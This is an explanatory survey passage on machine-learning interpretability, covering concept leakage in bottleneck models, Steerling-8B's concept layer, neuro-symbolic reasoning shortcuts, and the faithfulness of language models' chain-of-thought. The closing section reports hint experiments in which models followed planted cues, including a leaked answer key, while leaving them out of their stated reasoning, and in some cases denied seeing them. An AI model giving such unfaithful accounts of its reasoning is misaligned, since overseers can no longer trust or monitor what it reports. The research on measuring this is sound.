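A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, and the decision layer can learn to use it. Researchers call this leakage. For example, the small XOR network could have a bottleneck with a single concept, "at least one input is on", whose score is c = h1 − 1.1·h2, and a decision layer that computes ReLU(10c − 9).

| x1 | x2 | True concept | Score c | Output |
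|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The score, rounded to the nearest whole number, is right on every row, and so is the output. But the concept alone can't determine XOR, because it has the same value on the last three rows. The model succeeds because 0.9 encodes "both are on". If someone sees that at least one input is on and corrects the 0.9 to 1, the answer changes from right to wrong.

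The bird photographs have a similar problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the concept labels that Koh and colleagues prepared and most later work uses. These labels are the same for every photograph of a species, even if the bird's legs are out of sight. They agree with the original annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from careless annotators, but a model whose concepts match the species-level labels 97% of the time has probably recognised the species first and inferred the concepts from it, the reverse of the order given in its explanation.

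To measure how much the concepts can explain, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify species from only the annotations of individual photographs. The best classifier was correct 37.5% of the time. A concept bottleneck trained on the same annotations, but with the photographs as input, reached 58.2%. A concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as its score, reached 67.5%. Some of the extra 21 to 30 points may not be leakage, because photographs show details that yes/no labels omit, such as the exact shade of a wing.

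The two models passed the extra information to the decision in different ways. A new classifier that read only the concept scores of the ordinary bottleneck got 57.2%, nearly the model's own accuracy, so the information was in the scores. The same test on the embedding model gave 52.2%, 15 points below its own accuracy. Much of that model's decision therefore depended on numbers that a user reading the scores does not see. Saralajew and colleagues tested an embedding model trained on the species labels by blurring the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

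Leakage can even make the concepts' names irrelevant. De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier method that assigns each concept to particular classes and labels it only on images of those classes. When they used random words as concepts, the method still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy while using one or two concepts per decision. If a concept is positive for only one class, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class.

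### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, so that intermediate values such as 0.9 can't carry extra information. In the ordinary bird bottleneck trained on annotations of individual photographs, rounding reduced the accuracy obtainable using the scores from 57.2% to 52.1%. With labels shared by a whole species, it made almost no difference. Rounded scores can still identify the species, because eight yes/no values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and these models have 112 values.

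Another way to reduce leakage is to limit how many concepts a decision can use. De Santis and colleagues adjust the decision layer until five concepts account, on average, for at least 95% of the contribution to a class. With five concepts, their real concepts beat random words on the bird task, but with ten or more, the random words did about as well. They acknowledge that even the strict limit doesn't remove leakage, since random words still do much better than chance. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* reports that the researchers are considering adding more bottleneck layers to block more of it.

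Saralajew and colleagues limited what each concept score could depend on by replacing the image network with one that computes every score from a small patch of the photograph. Under species-wide labels, the accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations themselves support. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, and even smaller patches reduced it further. The new network may also differ in other ways, so patch size may not explain the whole drop. Letting the answer influence the scores, as in joint training, raised the 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 71%.

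Even with small patches, a network trained on species-wide labels often used the head to score concepts about the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. The patch with the strongest response was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Training on annotations of individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46% but lowered the figure for head concepts to 59%. The accuracy obtainable from the scores also fell, from 43% to 25%, and these annotations require someone to inspect every photograph.

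Some leakage may be acceptable if the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. Alternatively, a separate side channel can carry the missing information. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose side channel is trained not to duplicate the named concepts. A user then at least knows that part of the decision is unexplained. But Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept may have little effect if the side channel carries the same information.

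### Language models with a concept layer

No fixed list of a few hundred concepts could cover everything a language model writes about. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to build language models around explicit concepts. Many existing methods classify texts and have a single concept stage near the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) puts concept units at several layers instead, but the model learns these units during training, so they don't start with agreed names.

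The largest example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It is a diffusion model, meaning that it learns to fill in hidden tokens and can produce several at once. An automatic annotator labelled its training text with over 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its list of activations h into three parts:

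h = k + u + e

The part k comes from named concepts, u comes from a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learned, and e is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is the sum of the three parts' contributions. One can rank the named concepts by their contribution to a passage, and strengthen or suppress any of them to change what the model writes.

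The split is exact because e is defined as the remainder, so the parts would add up to h even if every concept had the wrong name. As a separate check on the names, a language model compared each one with the tokens its concept promotes and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. During training, Madsen and colleagues also sometimes substitute the labelled concepts for the predicted ones, which makes it harder for the predicted scores to carry extra information.

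Concepts reportedly account for 87.6% of the contributions to the output, measured by absolute value. This figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contribute 3 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 4 and the remainder −1, the share is 7/8, or 87.5%. The share would be the same if the named concepts contributed 1 and the unnamed ones 6, but a person could read much less of the decision.

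Even a perfect concept layer doesn't explain how the layers before it arrive at the concepts. For example, someone can learn that Steerling-8B chose a word because of a legal concept, but not how it arrived at that concept. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) therefore argues that a language model's computation should pass through several readable layers rather than one.

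### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin prefers models that are legible throughout. Her objection to explaining black boxes goes beyond the COMPAS case. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a legible model performs equally well.

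She also gives a reason to expect that such a model often exists. A task often has many accurate models (the Rashomon effect), and a large collection of them is likely to include a simple one. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one, because a task that depends on thousands of unrelated facts may have many accurate models and no simple ones.

De Santis and colleagues give a different reason for starting from a black box. It may have learned something that experts don't know, which a model built from the experts' concepts would leave out. They cite researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But this is a better argument for using a black box to discover concepts than for letting one decide about a patient.

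Yang argues that making a language model completely legible would reduce its capacity too much. On this view, superposition lets a model represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and the model would lose most of those concepts if every direction had a single clear meaning. But researchers disagree about how much language models depend on superposition, as the dispute over Cammarata's essay shows.

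None of these replies contradicts Rudin's proposal, which applies only if an interpretable model performs equally well. How often that happens depends on the kind of data.

### The accuracy price for tables, images and language

For tables of meaningful inputs, a legible model can be just as accurate, as with Rudin's three rules, which she reports match COMPAS. Craven and Shavlik's experiments suggest that part of the apparent loss in accuracy comes from failing to find the best legible model. Across their four tasks (two of which used DNA sequences), decision trees learned directly from the data were on average 6.6 points less accurate than the networks, but TREPAN's trees were only 2.5 points behind. One case and four old experiments with small networks are too little evidence that the loss is usually this small, but they are reason enough for a developer to check before assuming a large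 one.

For images, the price depends on whether the concepts cover the task. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that accuracy may fall when the answer depends on concepts missing from the list. Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays avoided this problem because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade. De Santis and colleagues compared bottlenecks on tasks without such a ready-made list, allowing about five concepts per decision:

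| Images | Ordinary network | Concepts from a language model | Concepts from the network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 58.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

Taking concepts from the network's own features removes most of the accuracy loss, but the remaining gap of 6.6 points on skin lesions still means 66 more mistakes per 1,000 images. Using more concepts per decision narrows the gap to about 4 points, but it makes the explanations longer and increases leakage, the use of information beyond the named concepts. Because these bottlenecks all leak to some extent, a model that used only the named concepts would presumably be less accurate. De Santis told MIT News that black boxes still outperform his team's models.

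For language, the only large-scale figures come from Guide Labs itself. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That difference makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. A better test is their comparison of smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. They conclude that the layer carries a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. One reason is that a concept list of fixed length takes up a smaller share of a larger model, falling from 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B. But this result is for a loose bottleneck, in which anything the named concepts miss can still reach the output through the other two parts.

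## What does a network joined to a logical reasoner explain?

The decision layer of a concept bottleneck is usually a weighted sum, which can't express a rule such as "exactly one of two inputs is on". A logical reasoner, a program that applies explicit rules to named symbols, can express such a rule. It can also list the rules it used, as MYCIN did. MYCIN got many of its facts from a physician, whereas a hybrid system gets its symbols from a network. How much a hybrid system can explain depends partly on whether it still uses the logic when it makes a decision.

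### Logic as a training penalty

Suppose a network looks at photographs of two lamps, and we know that exactly one lamp is always on. The network gives each lamp a probability of being on, p1 and p2. If we treat the two as independent, the probability that its answer obeys the rule is

P(rule) = p1·(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)·p2

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds −λ·log P(rule) to the ordinary training error. With p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.3, P(rule) is 0.66 and the penalty is 0.42λ. Lowering p2 to 0.1 raises P(rule) to 0.82 and cuts the penalty to 0.20λ, so training pushes the network towards answers that obey the rule.

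Logic Tensor Networks work similarly but treat the outputs as degrees of truth, which they combine using one of several fuzzy logics. In product logic, "a and b" is a·b, and "a or b" is a + b − a·b. In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.3, "exactly one lamp is on" is 0.64 true in product logic and 0.7 true in Gödel logic.

With either method, developers can discard the rule after training, which leaves no derivation to inspect. The network can also break the rule. On a new photograph, it might output 0.9 and 0.8, which means both lamps are on.

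Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a system to follow a rule and enforcing it. To enforce a rule, developers need a component that checks each output and rejects or repairs any that break it. One version, called a shield, blocks forbidden actions while the system is running. Its guarantee still depends on what the network detects, so a rule that a car must stop for pedestrians doesn't help if the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

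### Adding two handwritten digits

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the logic in the decision. Its standard example is adding two handwritten digits. A network looks at each image separately and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. A hand-written rule states that if the first image shows a and the second shows b, the sum is a + b. The reasoner then calculates

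P(sum = s) = Σ p(a)·q(b)

where p and q are the network's probabilities for the two images, and the sum covers all pairs with a + b = s. Suppose the first image is a 3 with probability 0.9 or a 5 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 5 with probability 0.8 or a 3 with probability 0.2.

| Reading | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 + 3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 6 |
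| 5 + 5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 10 |
| 5 + 3 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 8 |

The system answers 8, with a probability of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The reading "3 + 5" accounts for 97% of that, so "8, because the first image is a 3 and the second is a 5" is a good summary of the calculation. The explanation is also faithful, because this calculation produced the answer. Someone who sees that the second image is a 3 can correct the reading, which changes the answer to 6, with a probability of 0.9.

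The rule also lets the network learn digits from examples labelled only with their sum. If the label is 8, the reasoner can calculate from the sum that the first image is a 3 with probability 0.72/0.74, or 0.97. The second image is a 5 with the same probability, so training moves the network's 0.9 for the 3 and its 0.8 for the 5 towards 0.97. If the label were 6, only "3 + 3" would fit, and training would shift the network's prediction for the second image strongly from 5 towards 3.

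The derivation starts from the probability of 0.9, so it doesn't explain why the network read the first image as a 3. Marra and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest explaining that part with other methods, such as circuit tracing. But an engineer who finds a wrong sum can use the derivation to see which digit the network misread, and then examine only that step.

An answer can also have several equally likely derivations. If each image could equally well be a 3, a 4 or a 5, the sum 8 could come from 3 + 5, 4 + 4 or 5 + 3, each contributing a third of its probability. Reporting only one of these derivations would be misleading.

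### What exact reasoning costs

Two images of digits have 100 possible readings, and each further image multiplies that number by ten. Adding two 15-digit numbers involves 30 images and 10^30 possible readings. But the reasoner can work column by column, as people do on paper. Each column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so it checks at most 3,000 combinations for the whole sum.

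Many sets of rules have no such structure. Marra and colleagues point out that the general problem, weighted model counting, is #P-hard, so every known exact method can become impractically slow. Developers can compile the rules into a circuit that answers queries quickly, but the circuit may be exponentially large.

One solution is to stop the search early. Once the reasoner finds "3 + 5" in the example above, the probability of 8 must be at least 0.72, so no other sum can be more likely. The ApproxDPNL system stops when it has good enough guaranteed bounds on the exact probability. A user then sees only some of the readings but knows how much the missing ones could change the probability.

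Another solution, A-NeSI, trains a network to approximate the reasoner's calculations. This is faster, but it adds an opaque step to the part that the logic had made readable. Marra and colleagues warn that a generic network's output need not be consistent with what its inputs mean. For example, given probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 for two independent events, it may return something other than their product, 0.14, as the probability of both.

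### Right answers from wrong symbols

Learning symbols from final answers saves labelling work, but the network can learn the wrong symbols and still answer correctly. Suppose a network labels each of two lamps "on" or "off", and a rule outputs 1 if exactly one is on. If the training examples show only the correct output, the network could learn to swap the two labels, because the rule gives the same output either way.

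| True state of the lamps | Network's symbols | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | on, on | 0 |
| on, off | off, on | 1 |
| off, on | on, off | 1 |
| on, on | off, off | 0 |

All four outputs are correct, and the reasoner applies the rule exactly as written. But the derivation in the second row is "1, because the first lamp is off and the second is on", which is wrong about both lamps. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Unlike concept leakage, it doesn't depend on extra information hidden in the scores, since every symbol is a clear "on" or "off".

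The mistake matters when someone uses the symbols for another purpose. If an engineer adds a rule that raises an alarm when both lamps are on, the alarm will go off when both are dark. Marra and colleagues describe a more dangerous case from Marconato and colleagues. A car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so a network can label pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision. If developers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle could fail to stop for pedestrians.

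### Counting the shortcuts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Teso and colleagues define shortcuts as unintended solutions that satisfy the training objective as well as the intended solution does. They count the ways of assigning symbols to true states that still give the correct label for every training example. The count depends on the rules, the training data, the objective and the network's architecture, and each suggests a remedy.

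The lamp example is simple enough that the assignments can be counted by hand. The counts in the table apply when all four combinations occur in training and the network can learn any assignment its design allows. Only one of the assignments counted in each cell is intended.

| What training requires | One network reads both photographs together | The network reads each photograph separately |
|---|---|---|
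| Correct outputs only | 16 | 2 |
| The symbols must also allow the true states to be recovered | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers to "are both lamps on?" as well | 4 | 1 |
| Correct labels for both lamps in one of the four combinations | 8 | 1 |
| Correct labels for both lamps in all four combinations | 1 | 1 |

Reading each photograph separately removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts and takes almost no extra work, because the lamps are already in separate pictures. In a street scene, a system would first have to find and separate the objects.

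The second row is training the system to reconstruct the photographs from its symbols. This requires an additional network and can't detect the swap, because swapped symbols preserve all the information. Asking a second question works better here, since "are both lamps on?" has a different answer after the swap, but someone has to find a suitable question and label the answers. Labelling the symbols directly is the most reliable remedy, although it requires the work these systems were supposed to avoid.

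Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in experiments with semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog. Keeping the logic in the decision therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts, although it gives people symbols to check. The researchers concluded that shortcuts are hard to deal with and that this casts doubt on how interpretable existing hybrid systems are.

### Why digit addition can hide the problem

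If the training data include every pair of digits and the network reads each image separately, digit addition has no shortcuts. Only two zeros add up to 0, which fixes the meaning of 0. The sum of 0 and any other digit then fixes the meaning of that digit. A system can succeed on this benchmark and still be vulnerable to shortcuts on tasks with less informative labels.

Later benchmarks leave out some of the sums. One contains only 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the network can use only the digits from 0 to 4, training still fixes the meanings of 0 and 1, but there are three ways to read the others:

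| Reading of 2, 3 and 4 | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three are perfect on the training sums, but two fail on the new one. Marra and colleagues give an even weaker task, which requires only that the first two digits add up to a third, shown in another image. The network can satisfy this requirement by reading every image as 0.

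In 2024, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues published rsbench, a benchmark suite that includes tasks of this kind, driving scenes, and a tool for counting a task's shortcuts before training. It measures the accuracy of the symbols separately from the accuracy of the answers, and developers could do the same with their own systems. Labelling the symbols in a small test set takes far less work than labelling all the training data, and a few dozen labelled lamps would be enough to reveal the swap.

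### Uncertain symbols

When the labels fit two readings equally well, a cautious system would give both the same probability. For one lit and one dark lamp, "on, off" and "off, on" would each get 0.5. Two independent probabilities, one for each lamp, can't represent this. If both are 0.5, the rule outputs 1 only half the time. To make the output certain, one probability must be 1 and the other 0. Training on the outputs therefore rewards assigning symbols with high confidence, even when the data can't show whether they are right.

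Some hybrid systems avoid this problem. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice, and that some systems use graphical models in which symbols can depend on one another.

Another response is to train several networks, encourage them to learn different readings, and average their symbols. If half of them have learned the swap, the average for each lamp is 0.5, so the user can see that the symbols are unreliable. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues proposed such a method, BEARS, in 2024. It requires no labels for the symbols, but it multiplies the computation needed for training. It also flags unreliable symbols without correcting them.

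Marra and colleagues also consider training on people's ratings of a system's behaviour. Such training doesn't ensure that the symbols have their intended meanings, because a rater who sees only the correct final answers has no reason to object to the swap.

### Learning the rules as well

All the systems so far rely on someone to supply the rules. Logic of Hypotheses lets users supply only part of a rule. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, add a "choice" to ordinary logic, written as a list of candidates in square brackets. For example, a user who knows only part of the rule for the lamps could write

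(x1 or x2) and [not x1, not x2, not (x1 and x2)]

This stands for three possible formulas, and the third candidate gives the correct one. Each candidate has an adjustable weight, and the method ensures that exactly one weight in each list is above 0.5. It also adds random noise during training so that the system tries different candidates.

The learned formula has perfect fidelity to the logical part of the trained system, unlike most rules extracted from an ordinary network after training. This is because Bizzaro and Daniele use Gödel logic, where rounding the inputs to true or false before the calculation gives the same result as rounding the output afterwards. Product logic doesn't have this property. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.7 both round to true, so combining them with "and" should give true. Product logic multiplies them to get 0.42, which rounds to false, while Gödel logic takes the smaller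 input, 0.6, which rounds to true.

Tests of the method covered 12 tables of data and used the F1 score, averaged over the classes. This score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The learned formulas scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.89 for ordinary networks and 0.82 for decision trees. Most of the gap between the formulas and the networks came from two tables with many classes, one with 18 and one with 26. On the other ten, the formulas averaged 0.87 and the networks 0.89.

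A harder test used pictures of finished noughts-and-crosses boards, with a handwritten digit in each square in place of X, O or blank. The labels showed only whether X had won, so the system had to learn both the symbols and the rule. It found the exact formula, which lists the eight winning lines, in 4 of 30 runs. Converting a rival method to discrete logic reduced its score from 0.96 to 0.37.

After training, Bizzaro and Daniele named the symbols by checking which digits each output responded to. They could do this reliably because they knew what every square showed. In an application without such labels, the system could learn an equally good formula whose symbols nobody can name.

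They also simulated wildfire warnings with 2,048 examples, each made up of an aerial image and seven facts such as wind and humidity. When they supplied the full rule, the network learned to recognise forest and dry vegetation accurately from the warning labels alone. This rule is less symmetrical than the one for the lamps because forest always counts as fuel, while dry vegetation counts only when there is wind. Swapping the two would therefore produce wrong warnings on calm days. But in images with forest, dry vegetation makes no difference to the warning, so training on the labels can't correct mistakes about it.

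### Short rules, and what they miss

Neural Logic Networks replace ordinary neurons with units that compute "and" or "or". In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) give each connection a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight is the probability that a rule requires an input, and the size of a negative weight is the probability that the rule requires the input's absence. After training, they round each weight to −1, 0 or 1, whichever does the least harm, and remove unneeded connections. In their example, weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy" become 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that isn't green".

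This method was compared with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which adds up the weighted votes of many small rules. The scores are F1 percentages.

| Task | Examples | Neural Logic Network, F1 | Rules | RRL, F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 958 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 |
| Kidney disease | 400 | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 |
| Monk's second problem (an artificial logic task) | 432 | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 |
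| High or low income | 32,561 | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 |
| Balance scale | 625 | 53.8 | 72 | 78.8 | 169 |

On noughts and crosses, the Neural Logic Network found exactly the eight winning lines, while the RRL needed hundreds of rules to make the same predictions. On the last three tasks, the shorter rule lists scored 15 to 25 points lower. Part of that gap may come from how the scores were calculated. XGBoost, a strong standard method, scores 70.5 on the income data in this comparison but 82 in Bizzaro and Daniele's, which averages over both classes. An RRL score of 80.3 would be surprisingly high on this comparison's scale but ordinary on Bizzaro and Daniele's.

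The balance-scale task shows a different limit. Even a simple task can have a long explanation if the method's language doesn't suit it. The scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is greater. This rule is short in arithmetic, but expressing it with only "and", "or" and "not" requires listing the 625 cases.

Readable rules can also be false. Perreault and colleagues found four rules that correctly classify all 400 kidney patients. One of them is that a patient with diabetes has chronic kidney disease. This holds for everyone in this small dataset but not for patients in general, since many people with diabetes don't have the disease. They warn against treating the rules as proven. A physician can see immediately that the diabetes rule is wrong, which is an advantage over an ordinary network.

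Different training runs can also produce different rules. In one run on noughts and crosses, the system learned the rules for the three rows and three columns, but instead of the rules for the two diagonals, it learned that X wins if a diagonal contains no O. This version also had perfect accuracy. Building a network out of logic therefore doesn't remove the Rashomon effect, although it makes the alternatives easier to compare.

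### Explaining by comparison with other cases

Deep Arguing doesn't learn general rules. Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, use selected training examples as arguments for their own labels. Examples with the same label can support one another, and examples with different labels can attack one another. A network sets the initial strength of each argument and the weight of each attack or support. A new case attacks the examples that the network considers irrelevant to it. The system then repeatedly updates each argument's strength:

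strength = ReLU(initial strength + Σ weight × strength of the other argument)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system classifies a new photograph as a ship or a truck using one stored example of each, both with an initial strength of 1. The new photograph attacks the ship example with a weight of −0.2 and the truck example with a weight of −0.9, which reduces their strengths to 0.8 and 0.1. The conclusions "ship" and "truck" both start at 0.5. Each example supports its own conclusion with a weight of 0.5 and attacks the other with a weight of −0.5. "Ship" ends at 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.85 and "truck" at 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.4 = 0.15, so the system classifies the photograph as a ship.

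Gould and Toni tested the method on six tables of data and three sets of small images. Its F1 score was at most 1.3 points below an ordinary network's on every task except chess, where it was 6.5 points lower. On the images it did better than the ordinary networks, but some of those were weak. The one for handwritten digits, for example, scored only 93.5%, while Frosst and Hinton's was over 99% accurate.

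The main evidence for interpretability is a worked example of a ship photograph. The graph shows that the system treated all but one of the truck examples, and the only ship photographed from above, as irrelevant. This explains how the examples produced the answer, but not why the network classed an example as irrelevant, since it does that by comparing lists of numbers with no stated meaning. As in digit addition, the network does the hardest work before the readable part begins.

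### The case for hybrids

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that hybrids are the most promising way to build systems that combine pattern recognition with reliable reasoning, especially where explanations and trust matter. They argue that making networks larger is not enough, and point to continuing problems with symbolic reasoning in large models.

Digit addition illustrates the best argument for this position. Once a network can read digits, the same rule can add numbers of any length. An ordinary network trained on short sums isn't guaranteed to add longer ones correctly. Marra and colleagues cite experiments in which hybrids did better than purely neural systems when tested on longer sums than before, or on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more discs. They also suggest that a network may need less data if it doesn't have to learn rules that people already know.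 Logical solvers can handle some problems with millions of variables, far more than a person could work through.

These arguments are mostly about what hybrids can do. Their advantage for explanation is narrower but well supported. When the logic makes the decision, its derivation faithfully explains that step, and a person can check each symbol, correct any that are wrong, and rerun the rule.

### The case against

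Someone has to provide the knowledge that hybrid methods use, which is the most obvious objection to them. Bizzaro and Daniele note that many of these methods assume good rules are available. A wrong or overly strict rule can make a system worse. Rules for adding digits are easy to write, but nobody has a complete set of rules for recognising a balloon. Systems that learn their own rules reduce this problem, though their successes so far are on small tasks. The largest data table in Perreault and colleagues' comparison has 32,561 rows and 14 inputs.

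In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human knowledge, including in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If this pattern continues, hand-written logic may hold back performance. Belle and Marcus's claim about the weaknesses of large models could also soon be outdated, since new models appear every few months.

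However, Sutton's argument is about performance, and a network that reasons better doesn't necessarily produce a readable derivation. Scaling can also be combined with symbolic methods. Developers of the largest models already use solvers and proof checkers, both as tools and in training.

Researchers often claim that hybrids are understandable without testing whether they are. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022 and found that researchers seldom assessed whether an explanation matched the system's actual decision process. Only some papers included user studies, and those studies had no common standard. Many papers also claimed the best results yet on their tasks, so readability doesn't always reduce accuracy.

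The same pattern appears in a newer and larger survey, *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* by Mättas, Järv and Tammet. It covers work from 2020 to mid-2026 and rates the evidence for each type of benefit. Only 5 of the 140 ratings for performance in its table are "claimed" or "not evaluated", compared with 36 of 83 (43%) for understandability. A paper can appear in several rows, so these are not counts of separate studies. Even a "measured" rating doesn't guarantee that the symbols mean what their names suggest, because a paper can receive this rating for measuring something else, such as how short the rules are.

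## Can a language model's stated reasons be trusted, and do formal checkers help?

A hybrid system can derive the sum of two handwritten digits because somebody wrote the rule for addition. A language model can give reasons in ordinary English for an answer on almost any subject without anyone writing such rules first. Many recent models also write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These explanations are easier to obtain and read than any other kind, but that doesn't mean they are faithful.

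### Reasons are part of the output

A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces the rest of its text, one token at a time, by processing the text so far and picking a likely continuation. MYCIN's explanations were translations of a record of the rules it had tried, but nothing in a language model's procedure forces its reasons to match the calculation that produced its answer.

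Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. People usually explain addition this way, so the model would probably give that explanation however it had computed the sum.

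Steps written before the answer are more likely to affect it, because they become part of the input for everything that follows. Suppose a model writes "the applicant has missed four payments" and then "reject". To test whether the first sentence contributed, someone can change "four" to "no" and let the model continue. If it still rejects the applicant, the sentence probably made little difference, although the model may instead have relied on the original application. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect on the models' answers varied substantially between tasks.

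*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the cue |
| Writing gives the model more room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Delete or corrupt parts of the reasoning | The answers don't change as the words would suggest |
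| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning but keep its apparent meaning | The model does worse |

The second problem can arise because every extra token gives the model another round of calculation, even if the token is irrelevant. The best-known evidence on unfaithful reasoning comes from the first test.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In a typical version, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a complete account of the decision should mention it. Turpin and colleagues found that such hints systematically changed models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes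 later cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint, although their answers had followed it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

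These figures don't show that models became more faithful between the two studies. Both tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's. He attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may also have been updated. The measured rate also depends on the judging procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 produced Young's main figures by reading the reasoning and deciding whether it relied on the hint. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

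Comparisons between hints within the study are more informative, since they use the same models, questions and judge:

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
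| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option in an answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The reasoning mentioned the answer key more than twice as often as the model's own supposed earlier choice. This is bad for ordinary users, who are much more likely to mention an expert's opinion or a previous answer than a stolen answer key. Some of the 35.5% figure may be an artefact, though, because the earlier-choice hint changed only about 11% of answers, and almost any addition to a prompt can change the answer of a model that was nearly undecided. In those cases the hint's content would have had no influence to report.

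Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the questions asked the models to select an option, so a short answer didn't need to mention the hint. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it.

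### Cues that arrive in documents

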